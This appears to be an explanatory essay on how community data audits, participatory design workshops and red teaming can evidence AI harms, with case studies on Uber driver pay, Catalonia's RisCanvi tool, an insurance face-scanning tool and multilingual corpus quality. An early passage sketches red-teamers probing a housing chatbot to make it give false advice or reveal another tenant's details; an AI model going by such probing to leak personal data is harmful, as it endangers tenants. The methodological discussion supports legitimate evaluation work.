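# Community data audits, participatory design sessions and red teaming as evidence of harm from AI systems

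## The three methods and the kinds of claim they can support

Community data audits, participatory design sessions and red teaming are three ways for people outside a development team to show that an AI system does harm. In a community data audit, affected people supply, obtain or inspect data about a system and help decide what to investigate. A participatory design session is a structured workshop where a facilitator helps affected people identify a system's harms or design changes to it. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave in harmful or forbidden ways.

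Suppose a city's housing office puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about rent support, such as who qualifies, which documents to send and when the deadline is. Some claimants suspect that it turns eligible people away. In a community data audit, a tenants' association would ask its members for their saved conversations and their letters from the office, then count how often the chatbot had told an eligible person "no". In a participatory design session, a dozen claimants would go through printouts of the screens together. A home carer whose hours change every week might point out that the chatbot asks for "monthly income", and that because she has no such figure, she guesses high and is refused. Red-teamers would pose as claimants and contradict themselves, switch language partway through or claim to be somebody else, to see whether the chatbot gives false advice or reveals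 another tenant's details.

### Where the methods come from

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the audit, in this sense, to activist research in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations and researchers ran "community self-surveys" of race relations. Residents organised these studies and did the interviewing themselves, with training from the researchers. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large tests in which real people went looking for a home, and these showed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country. Social scientists later moved to correspondence studies, which send employers or landlords fictitious applications that differ only in a detail such as a name that signals race. These studies gave tighter control and needed only a few researchers, and the community partners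 largely dropped out. In AI, people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, even if it includes no experiment.

Participatory design grew out of Scandinavian trade unions' worries about computers at work. Bødker and Kyng (2018), in *Participatory Design that Matters*, start its history with a Norwegian metalworkers' project of 1971–73. At one factory, the project found that a new production-planning system would inevitably lead to more overtime, and that workers could type data into the shop-floor terminals but not get information out. A decade later, the Nordic graphic workers' unions started UTOPIA, a project on newspaper production. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall in *Co-operative Design* that printers and researchers worked out page make-up together using a wooden mouse and a cardboard laser printer. The workshop techniques spread widely, but they could not replace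 what was lost as the unions weakened and the political programme faded. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that the union made participation in UTOPIA meaningful because it had power of its own.

Red teaming has a longer history, and accounts of its name differ. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military with the term and take the red to be the Soviet Union's. By 1972 "tiger teams" had tried to get round the security controls of the US military's shared computers, and MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that serious attempts seemed always to succeed. AI companies took up red teaming in earnest after the release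 of ChatGPT in November 2022, and widened it beyond break-ins to include provoking a model into hateful, biased or false output.

The three traditions differ on who should be told about a finding. UTOPIA, a participatory design project, sent its final newsletter to all of the roughly 50,000 members of the graphic unions. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) described red teams as something an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, and listed "leaking" findings to outsiders among the ways a red team can fail. Red teaming was designed for insiders, although outsiders now use it to test public chatbots.

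### Harm and vulnerability

A harm is a setback to someone's interests caused by how an AI system is designed, deployed or used. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition in *What Comes After Harm?* A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. A red-teamer who gets a test copy of the housing chatbot to print an invented tenant's address has found a vulnerability. The vulnerability leads to harm when a violent former partner uses it to get a real tenant's address.

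A red-teamer's transcript that shows a system can reveal someone's address does not contain the facts needed to show that harm would follow. Somebody has to want the address, work out how to get it, and act on it. Security specialists discuss this in terms of risk, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) defines as the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability, together with the severity of the result.

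AI systems can also cause harm without malfunctioning. The Norwegian planning system would have produced its overtime while working as management intended. The carer's refusal is similar because the chatbot applies the income rule correctly to the number she typed. A tester looking for forbidden output could spend a week on that chatbot and miss her problem, because no single answer in the conversation is wrong.

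### What one bad answer proves

Suppose a tenant whose first language is Polish has saved a conversation in which the chatbot told her that she does not qualify for rent support. If the transcript is genuine and the rules do cover her, it is an existence finding, which is evidence that a failure can happen at least once. Such findings are more useful than people tend to assume when they dismiss them as anecdotes. If the supplier has promised that the chatbot never misstates the rules, one transcript refutes that promise, even if ten thousand other conversations were correct.

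The transcript doesn't show how often the failure happens, or to whom. Establishing that requires a rate finding, which is a claim about a defined population. The tenants' association might collect 400 conversations, 60 of them (15 per cent) with the same wrong answer. Whether the rate across all conversations is close to 15 per cent depends on how the 400 were collected, which the conversations themselves don't show. If members chose whether to send theirs in, those with a grievance had more reason to do so, a bias known as self-selection. If the chatbot held 20,000 conversations that month, the association would then know only that at least 60 went wrong and at least 340 went right, so the true rate lies between 0.3 and 98.3 per cent. If it had instead drawn 400 conversations at random from the office's logs and found the same 60 errors, it could put the rate between about 11.5 and 18.5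 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The population an audit studies matters as much as the count. Vecchione and colleagues illustrate this with an audit of HireVue, whose software assesses job applicants. The auditors reported finding no bias but gave no details of the dataset they used. A gap between groups that is absent in one population may well appear in another, so without those details a reader cannot tell whose treatment the result describes.

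A causal finding is evidence that the system, and not something else, produced the outcome. The Polish-speaking tenant's story raises two causal questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether her language led to the wrong answer. A matched test works well here. The tester puts the same facts to the chatbot in Polish and in English, many times each because its answers vary from run to run, and compares the results. If the answers differ consistently while everything else stays the same, the language must be causing the difference. The second question is whether the wrong answer cost her the money. Prompting the chatbot can't settle this, because she might have missed the deadline anyway, or a clerk might have told her the same thing by telephone. The association would have to compare claimants who relied on the chatbot with similar claimants who did not.

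These findings cannot be ranked so that each one includes those below it. The matched test can establish that language changes the answer, but it gives no estimate of how many real claimants lose out, because nobody knows how many of them write the way the test script does. A sound rate from the office's logs would not explain the cause.

People easily confuse the three in public argument, as a 2019 case shows. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, though the couple had access to the same assets. Many others replied with similar stories, the press covered it, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation, which eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing. The original post was decent evidence that such a gap could exist in one household. The replies came from a self-selected group and couldn't establish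 how common such gaps were or what caused them. They were still enough to prompt an investigation by a regulator with the power to examine both questions.

### Reliability, validity and coverage

Reliability is the degree to which another group, using the same method on the same system, would reach the same findings. Validity is the degree to which a finding or number measures what it is said to measure. Coverage is the share of a system's real harms that a method can find. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, often because the steps its users took to improve one made the other worse.

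The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, tested Amazon's face-recognition product and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. The test was presumably reliable, since anyone who repeated it with the same photographs and settings would get much the same result. Amazon disputed its validity because the testers had accepted matches at 80 per cent confidence, whereas the company recommended 99 per cent for public-safety uses. The group replied that 80 per cent was the product's default setting. Both sides could agree on every match and still disagree about whether the test measured what happens when police officers use the product. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing systems under actual conditions of use, and on that view the default is the better choice, at least until someone shows that police forces change it.

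Red-team numbers raise the same problem. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge decides produced the unwanted behaviour, and the judge is frequently another AI model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such a rate measures a system's safety at all. A team that counts any rude reply from the housing chatbot as a success will publish a very different percentage from a team that counts only false statements about eligibility, even though both tested the same software.

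Coverage is the hardest of the three to judge, because nobody has a full list of harms to measure it against. Sometimes a later study shows what earlier ones missed. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants to a job offer. Most of the others stopped at the invitation to interview, and the review found substantial further discrimination after that point. The tight control that made those studies persuasive had also confined them to a stage that researchers could test with written applications.

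A red team's failure to find problems is weak evidence that a system is safe. Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer who worked on computer security in the 1970s, thought that a system might survive a tiger team, an early form of red team, only because the team lacked skill or imagination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that when an AI red team finds no risks, this does not imply that the risks are low. It adds that the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change the outcome significantly, which also casts doubt on the reliability of the results.

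Workshops tend to have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, brought together 12 members of the public to examine SPARRA, a Scottish system that predicts a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within the next year. The participants named possible harms fairly easily, if not very precisely. The harm they clearly ranked first was that inaccurate scores for patients with little access to resources could delay their diagnoses, but they struggled to say how anyone would measure it. They wanted to identify these patients by income or employment status, and the data behind SPARRA include neither. The sessions therefore produced a plausible harm that could not be confirmed or ruled out with existing figures. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how often the harm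 occurs, and 12 other people might have ranked a different harm first.

A facilitator can make agreement between groups more likely by giving everyone the same worksheet. *Queering the Audits*, a 2026 study of workshops on AI harms to queer communities, acknowledges that its worksheets and guiding questions may have steered separate groups towards similar findings. Standard questions make findings more reliable, but they miss whatever nobody thought to ask about.

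### Degrees of participation

How much of an investigation the affected people control also varies widely. At the low end, they only supply data. The Markup, a news organisation, had a panel of volunteers install and run a custom browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. The SPARRA participants did more, since they named harms, ranked them and proposed measures, but the researchers had chosen the system and set the agenda. Affected people had more control in the self-surveys of the 1950s, which communities organised themselves, and in UTOPIA, which unions initiated. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, written for developers, covers a similar range, from people who volunteer their data to panels that oversee a system already in use.

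Whoever sets the questions affects what the evidence can be about. If the housing office designs the study, it may well ask whether claimants find the chatbot easy to use, while the tenants' association would ask who lost money. Both could use the same 400 conversations, but only the association would be looking for the harm. However, more participation does not make a number more accurate. If the association sets every question but relies on whatever its members send in, its sample is still self-selected.

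Labels such as "community-led" are poor guides to a study's method or the claims it can support. *Queering the Audits* describes its method as community-based auditing. Its participants were conference attendees who had 30 minutes to analyze case studies written by the researchers, which covered types of system rather than deployed products. On a strict definition, that is a participatory design session, and the word "audit" would mislead readers who took it to mean an inspection of a live system's records. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which presents a tool for communities to evaluate language models, cites earlier work showing that people without technical training can lead investigations of a whole system when they get support in forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and communicating the results. "Lead" is a fair description of their role, but whoever builds the support has some influence over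 which hypotheses are easy to form.

Calling an audit a "community" audit also leaves open who should take part. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, ran four workshops with 22 public school teachers in Hawai'i on how to check AI output for cultural misrepresentation. One example was a ChatGPT answer about Captain Cook that left out the diseases his crew brought to the islands. Recognizing that omission as a failure requires knowing the history, and teachers differ in cultural background and familiarity with AI. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the choice of auditors as a design question in its own right. In the housing case, an association made up mostly of English-speaking tenants could run a fully independent audit and never collect a conversation in Polish.

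## Audits built on records that affected people pool or obtain

An outside group needs records of what a system did to show how often it fails, but the company or agency that runs the system usually doesn't share them. The tenants' association in the housing example had only its members' saved conversations. Some groups have obtained many more records, either by using a system in a planned way to create new ones or by making the operator hand over its own files.

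### Planning an audit without the operator's help

In its *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023), Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, sets out nine steps for investigating a system whose operator does not cooperate. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes what the community does in each step.

Six of the steps are planning. The auditors and the community choose a system, study the setting in which it works, and map everybody who builds it, uses it or lives with its results. The auditors are supposed to do most of the listening at this stage. The map matters because a system's users may not be the people it affects. For example, a personnel officer uses CV-screening software, but its mistakes harm the applicants. The fourth step is to find out what data the auditors can lawfully get. The fifth is to build an alliance with civil-society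 groups, and the sixth is to agree on the questions, the methods and what the community wants to do with the results. Data collection, analysis and recommendations follow. Galdon-Clavell and her co-authors want the community to lead the parts of the analysis that draw on its own knowledge, and the auditors to explain the rest well enough for members to follow.

In this procedure, the search for data comes before the design of the study. This order is realistic, but it can exclude a harm that left no obtainable record before anyone has asked a question about it.

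Galdon-Clavell and colleagues offer seven methods, which they rank from the most direct community participation to the least.

| Method | What it involves | What the community does |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental use | Real users carry out planned tasks and record how the system responds | Helps design the tasks and plays the users |
| Crowdsourcing | People donate records of their ordinary use | Supplies the data |
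| Ethnography | Researchers observe and interview people who deal with the system | Shares its practices and views |
| Comparative output | Auditors compare predictions with what later happened, or with another system | May supply records where official statistics are missing or too coarse |
| Sock puppets | Auditors run fake accounts with chosen traits | Advises, or helps to invent the characters |
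| Scraping | A person or a script sends repeated queries and saves the answers | Advises and observes |
| Code audit | Auditors with inside access read the code and training data | Advises and observes |

The ranking does not measure the strength of the evidence. Donated records come from real people, though self-selected ones, and sock puppets allow the controlled comparison needed to establish cause. Experimental use comes closest to offering both, because real people take part under fixed conditions, but it is slow because each data point takes somebody's time.

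### How drivers obtained Uber's records

People in the European Union and the United Kingdom can also make a data access request, a legal demand for a copy of the data an organisation holds on them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used such requests to audit how Uber pays its British drivers.

When Uber started in the UK, fares depended on distance and time, and the company kept a fixed share of 20 per cent, later 25. In February 2023 it announced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer, according to drivers and their representatives, the system covered the whole country. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on place, time and factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers' weekly statements stopped showing what passengers had paid, and Uber bars drivers from asking, so drivers could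 not work out Uber's share from their own pay.

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that represents gig workers, had drivers sign an affidavit that allowed it to request their data from Uber. Each reply contained 40 to 45 files, most of them tables from different parts of the company's systems. The researchers spent days at a time in the organisation's office learning to read the files. They wrote software that ran on a single laptop there, and they removed names and disguised driver numbers before taking any data away for the larger analysis. The resulting dataset covered more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

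Records like these reduce the self-selection that weakened the collection by the tenants' association. A driver's file includes ordinary trips as well as bad ones, so most of the remaining bias comes from which drivers chose to take part. Uber would also find it awkward to dispute entries from its own systems.

However, the company designed the files for its own purposes. They contain no trip number that links a passenger's fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers had to match the two by their timestamps. Getting the files often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Binns and colleagues advise researchers not to attempt this lightly or without an organisation that can share the burden.

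### What 15 drivers changed

Before deciding what to measure, the researchers held what was in effect a participatory design session with 15 drivers as part of the audit. One of the researchers and an organiser from Worker Info Exchange led it together. The drivers looked at draft charts of data like their own and argued about what the charts left out.

Uber and its drivers disagreed about what counts as working time. Uber counts the minutes from accepting a job to dropping the passenger off. An employment tribunal had ruled that waiting for a job with the app on also counts, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. When the researchers showed drivers a graph with both versions, the drivers called the tribunal's "the real line", and the study reported pay both ways. Another driver described a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. His account was evidence that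 such a split could occur, and the researchers could look for others across all the trips they could match. Drivers also complained that they were waiting longer between jobs, and some suspected that the app offered them fewer trips after they turned down a badly paid one. The researchers added waiting time and acceptance rates to their list.

### Pay under two definitions of an hour

The choice of definition turned out to affect more than the level of pay.

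| Average pay per hour | Waiting time counted (tribunal) | Waiting time left out (Uber) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | £15.98 | £29.46 |
| Year before dynamic pricing, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £37.01 |
| Year after dynamic pricing | £19.06 | £35.91 |
| Change between the two years | −14% | −3% |

All of these figures are before deducting fuel, insurance and repairs. The first row includes the pandemic, when drivers spent a lot of time waiting, and appears not to be adjusted for inflation, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

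Dividing the tribunal figure by the Uber figure shows roughly what share of a driver's time on the app was paid: about 60 per cent in the year before dynamic pricing and 53 per cent in the year after. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits, which Uber's definition excludes. Binns and colleagues found the same thing when they measured waiting directly. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

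An average can also change because different people are in it, so the researchers looked separately at the 114 drivers who had data for every month from February 2022 to February 2024. They compared each driver's hourly pay before and after dynamic pricing. Ninety-three earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07.

The panel's fall is the study's most persuasive evidence on pay, because new drivers joining the sample cannot explain it. The newcomers earned more than the established drivers and raised the overall average. The paper describes the panel's fall as larger than the fall across all drivers, but its figures for all drivers (£22.20 to £19.06) show a larger drop. It mentions an inflation adjustment only for the all-driver figures, so the two falls may not be comparable. The panel also excludes drivers who quit during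 the two years, some of whom may have left because their pay had fallen most.

The researchers looked for what set the 21 apart. Hours worked and years of experience made no clear difference. Drivers whose pay held up had accepted somewhat more of the jobs offered to them, and more of their trips paid them close to 76 per cent of the fare, but neither gap was large. It remains possible that the app penalises refusals.

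### Two true figures for Uber's cut

After press reports that Uber sometimes took nearly half of a fare, a company spokesman said this was not true when averaged over a week, and that Uber's share had been stable for years. The audit's averages are consistent with his claim, since Uber's mean cut was 25 per cent both before and after dynamic pricing. However, the median cut rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and Uber took more than half of the fare on some trips.

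Both can hold because the files include loss-making trips, which lower the mean. Suppose that Uber keeps 40, 35, 29 and 26 per cent of the fare on four trips, and on a fifth pays the driver 5 per cent more than the passenger paid. The mean cut is 25 per cent, but the median is 29. A company that cites the mean and a driver who says that Uber usually takes more than a quarter are both describing the data correctly. Only 46 per cent of the drivers kept an average of 75 per cent or more of the fare.

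Neither figure gives Uber's share of the total fares, because each counts a short trip and a long one equally. If Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its mean cut is 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 per cent. Binns and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which Uber kept a larger share the more a passenger paid per minute. They estimate that the amount Uber kept per driver for each hour on a trip rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70.

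That last number deserves less weight than the others. The earlier period runs from January 2020 to February 2022, and according to the paper, Uber's commission was still 20 per cent during the first of those years, so part of the increase came before dynamic pricing. The paper does not mention adjusting the two amounts for inflation, which was high in Britain at the time. It also assumes that Uber's other costs per trip were small and steady.

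Uber and the researchers also define Uber's cut differently. Uber subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees before calculating the weekly average it now shows drivers. The researchers did not subtract discounts, reasoning that the full price is what Uber thinks the trip is worth. Uber's treatment of discounts might be better for measuring what share of the passenger's actual payment reached the driver.

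Finally, the data lack passenger fares for the year before dynamic pricing began. From February 2022, the field that had held the fare held something else, apparently because Uber had reorganised its payments after the Supreme Court ruling. The researchers therefore have no figure for Uber's cut in that year. They compare dynamic pricing with the fixed commission of earlier years, and nobody outside the company can check whether the cut had already begun to change.

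### How far the Uber findings reach

The 258 drivers are a tiny part of a British workforce of about 100,000, but the size of the sample matters less than how it was recruited. If the 114 in the panel had been chosen at random, the finding that 82 per cent of them earned less would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Instead, they volunteered through an organisation that drivers may seek out because they already have a grievance. Binns and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their sample with other sources. Its balance of men and women was typical. They call it slightly younger, which seems to understate the difference, since 58 per cent were under 40, against 52 per cent in a 2019 study that used Uber's own records and 32 per cent in official figures for London's whole private-hire trade.

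Dynamic pricing clearly explains why Uber's cut now varies from trip to trip, which it could not do under a fixed commission. But the study cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting from other changes in the same months, such as passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Drivers at the session offered a rival explanation, that Uber had recruited too many people. Drivers in towns that did not yet have dynamic pricing would have made a useful comparison group, but Uber never published the dates when it was introduced in each region.

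The study's claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker. The researchers trained simple statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, while one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned over the years may no longer help them. But in their own table, a model trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024, and one trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023. If old patterns had stopped working, those models should have failed too. A score as extreme as −54 could also come from a change in how Uber recorded some field in 2022.

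Other workers have pooled pay data without making an access request for each person. Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland worked with worker groups to develop the Shipt Calculator, which let people who work through the American delivery app Shipt track their pay and share the totals. The pooled data showed that a new pay algorithm had affected workers unevenly. Binns and colleagues modelled parts of their audit on the Shipt Calculator and saw the same kind of split among Uber drivers. FairFare, a later project by Calacci and others, gathers drivers' trip data to estimate Uber's cut in the United States, and influenced a Colorado law on what platforms must tell drivers before a trip. Both tools depend on volunteers, as the British audit did.

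### RisCanvi and the charge of randomness

Catalonia has used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and score 43 risk factors, such as education, addiction and history of violence. The scores produce a red, yellow or green rating, which goes into the report a judge reads when the prisoner applies for parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quoted a justice official who confirmed that no outsider had audited RisCanvi in eleven years.

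Eticas published its own audit in 2024, working with Irídia, a civil-rights group that defends prisoners. Irídia identified prisoners, prison staff, lawyers and others around the system to interview, won their trust and carried out the interviews. According to Galdon-Clavell and colleagues, the prisoners knew least about the tool, and staff said they did not understand it and did not feel able to contradict its ratings. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* adds that staff changed the result in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. That figure alone does not show whether staff deferred to the tool or usually agreed with it, but the interviews make deference more likely.

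For the second, statistical half of the audit, Eticas used data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015, the only public dataset it could find, Desmarais (2024) reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*. Eticas compared these data with RisCanvi's risk factors and found what it called arbitrary correlations, which it took as a sign that the tool assigns risk inconsistently. Its auditors describe the material as proxy data, meaning that it stands in for the tool's own records, so a weak relationship may reflect flaws in either the tool or the proxy.

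The figure of 7,713 is the Eticas audit's estimate of how many people RisCanvi had affected as of 2022. Eticas did not test those people's ratings, so its audit does not show that 7,713 prisoners received "statistically random" results. A second audit, by the data firm Dribia, had access to the justice department's own records and shows that the ratings were not random. Dribia's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) reports a standard measure called the AUC, which is the chance that a prisoner who reoffended had a higher risk score than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. RisCanvi scored 0.68 for violent reoffending. For self-harm, it scored 0.80 on the full assessment and 0.85 on the shorter screening version. Only the screening version's forecast of who would break the terms of their sentence, at 0.57, was close to chance.

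These scores are not enough to show that the tool is sound, because a judge sees the rating and not the underlying score. Dribia found that the full assessment failed to rate 72 per cent of violent reoffenders as high-risk, but gave that rating to 10 per cent of the prisoners who did not reoffend violently. If 50 prisoners in every 1,000 reoffend violently, in line with the rate of roughly 5 per cent that Dribia gives for the outcomes it studied, the tool would rate about 110 of the 1,000 as high-risk, and only 14 of those would reoffend violently. The screening version missed every prisoner who broke the terms of a sentence. "Substantial deficiencies", the phrase Eticas used, is a fair description of these results, but "random" is not.

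The audits also differ on bias. Well before Eticas published its audit, its founder, Gemma Galdon-Clavell, warned in El Periódico (2021) that RisCanvi could overestimate the danger posed by prisoners from disadvantaged groups. A university team studying the system told the same newspaper that it had so far found no sign of bias. Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full assessment, but found that the screening version underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and prisoners under 30. The full assessment also wrongly rated people convicted of property crimes as high-risk more often than others, a finding that is the closest either audit came to testing Galdon-Clavell's warning about disadvantaged groups.

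Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the tool's development at the University of Barcelona, told Desmarais that RisCanvi does its job by reducing mistakes over whom to release. He also objected that it had changed substantially since 2015, the year of Eticas' data, and that since 2016 it had separated different kinds of reoffending. This is a reasonable complaint about the statistics, but it does not affect the interviews. Dribia's review of the software found that the code had no documentation and that any change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier, which supports what staff had said about opacity. The Catalan justice department did not answer Desmarais's request for comment.

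Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo (2021), in *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool With Machine Learning*, used the same kind of data to build models that outperformed RisCanvi's formula, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.73. Dribia's replacement model also outperformed the formula. Neither improvement would help a prisoner who has never heard of the tool to challenge a rating, a problem that only the interviews revealed.

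### Face recognition and Down syndrome

Azul, a tool that Zurich Insurance Group created in Spain, uses a webcam image of a customer's face to estimate their age, body mass index and whether they smoke, and quotes a price for life insurance. Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023) tested Azul on 40 people, half of whom had Down syndrome. Cedown Jerez, an association that supports people with the condition, recruited participants, who trusted the auditors with their data largely because they already trusted the association.

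Eticas reports an age error rate of 7.19 per cent for people with Down syndrome and 4.45 per cent for the others. With 20 people in each group, one or two badly misread faces could produce much of that gap. The audit's most striking case is a woman of 23 whose age Azul estimated as five. This clearly shows that such large errors happen, but it is little evidence that they are linked to disability, because errors of 18 years or more occurred in both groups.

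Eticas then ran DeepFace, a freely available package for analysing faces, on photographs of people with Down syndrome and of celebrities without it. The software identified gender correctly for 72 per cent of the first set and 97 per cent of the second. Among women the figures were 43 and 80 per cent. The gap is large, but celebrity portraits are an odd comparison because they are often professional pictures and the developers may well have trained the software on some of the same faces. The two figures for the celebrities are also hard to reconcile. If the software got a fifth of the women wrong but still scored 97 per cent overall, women made up at most about 15 per cent of the set, unless one of the figures is mistaken.

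The audit found a vulnerability but did not show that it caused harm. It measured misread faces and did not trace any customer who got a worse quote or lost cover because of one.

### Ride-hailing in Roma neighbourhoods

Eticas has also studied ride-hailing apps in Spain. Its *Adversarial Audit of ride hailing platforms* (2024) raised the possibility that the pricing algorithms of Uber, Bolt and Cabify amount to price-fixing. Cabify told Computer Weekly that it had never set prices together with another technology company, and that Spain's competition authority had accepted this in 2020. Uber and Bolt did not respond. Similar prices would be weak evidence of an agreement, because companies facing the same changes in demand, such as those caused by rain or a football match, tend to raise their fares at the same time.

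A newer audit examines whether such apps charge more or give worse service in and around Roma settlements. It was still in progress in January 2025 and is not among the seven published audits listed in Eticas Foundation's *Community-Led AI Audits*, so it has a method but no findings yet. The auditors first needed to know where the settlements are. Many are informal and temporary, and their residents have good reason to avoid official censuses, so no public map exists. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, supplied its own dataset of locations.

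Scraping could not have produced that map, and without it the auditors could collect thousands of fares and still not know which ones to compare. To show that the apps treat Roma areas differently, they will need to compare fares there with fares in other areas that are equally far from the centre and equally short of drivers. They will also have to keep the map secure, because if it leaked, anyone who wanted to clear the informal settlements could use it against the people living there.

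## Communities checking the data that systems are trained on

Besides a system's outputs, such as fares, risk ratings and face readings, people outside the company can inspect its training data, the text or pictures from which it learned. A language model learns mostly from web pages, which developers collect in bulk and sort with software that predicts each page's language. Nobody reads more than a tiny part of the result. If the software has filed Czech pages under Slovak, a Slovak speaker would notice within minutes, but the development team may not include one.

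The inspectors pick lines from the dataset at random, agree on a short list of labels and give each line a label. Two people label some of the same lines to check how often they agree. The share of bad lines in the sample is an estimate of the share in the whole dataset.

### A hundred lines from each of 205 corpora

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for later inspections. They recruited 51 volunteers from language-technology research, many of them through Masakhane, a grass-roots network for African languages. The volunteers checked 205 corpora, each the part of a larger public collection filed under one language. Three of the five collections (CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix) pair sentences with their supposed translations, and the other two (OSCAR and mC4) contain text without translations.

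The volunteers took 100 random lines from each corpus, or every line if there were fewer than 100. They labelled each line as correct and natural, correct but very short, correct but boilerplate (such as "Reference number: 13634"), a wrong translation, in the wrong language, or not language at all. The table counts lines with any of the three "correct" labels as usable.

| Collection | Corpora checked | Under half usable | Nothing usable in the sample | Average usable, languages weighted equally | Average usable, languages weighted by size |
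|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 44 | 7 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 4 | 0 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 19 | 1 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 11 | 7 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 9 | 0 | 72% | 93% |

Of the 205 corpora, 87 were less than half usable, and 15 samples contained nothing usable. Much of mC4's "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. One English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK was paired with a Dutch "translation" naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. In a separate check of JW300, a collection taken from a religious website, 48 corpora labeled as sign languages turned out to be ordinary written text, mostly English or Spanish.

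The last two columns help explain why nobody had reported most of this before. English alone makes up 36 per cent of mC4, and a randomly chosen line has a 63 per cent chance of being in one of the eight largest languages, all nearly clean. A developer who spot-checks the whole collection will therefore mostly read good text. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) argues for auditing each language separately in safety training data, where poor data in one language could contribute to unsafe answers in that language. A dataset advertised as the work of professional native-speaker translators may still include a language whose text was machine-translated and checked by one person.

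The 87 corpora are 42 per cent of those inspected, but this share isn't an estimate for the five collections as a whole, because the volunteers chose the smallest corpora and added languages for which they could find a speaker.

### What a sample can and cannot show

The standard error of a share *p* in a random sample of *n* lines is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 50 of 100 sampled lines are unusable, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, about 10 points either way, so the true share probably lies between 40 and 60 per cent. The margin is almost the same for a corpus of a hundred thousand lines as for one of a hundred million. Halving it would take 400 lines, which is seldom worth the effort, since the corpus needs cleaning whether 40 or 60 per cent of it is unusable.

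Small samples often miss rare items. If one line in 1,000 reveals somebody's medical history, a sample of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such line. Finding none in 100 is compatible with a true share of up to about 3 per cent, which would be 300,000 lines in a corpus of ten million. At a rate of one in 1,000, inspectors would need to read about 3,000 lines to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Kreutzer and colleagues report that checking 100 lines took from under two minutes, for a native speaker reading clean English, to two hours, for someone who did not know the language.

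The same arithmetic applies to rare usable pairs. The sample from CCAligned's corpus for Fula, a West African language, contained no usable pairs, but the full corpus of 73,022 pairs could still contain about 2,200. The volunteers read all 12 pairs in CCAligned's Silesian corpus and found none usable, so that count is exact.

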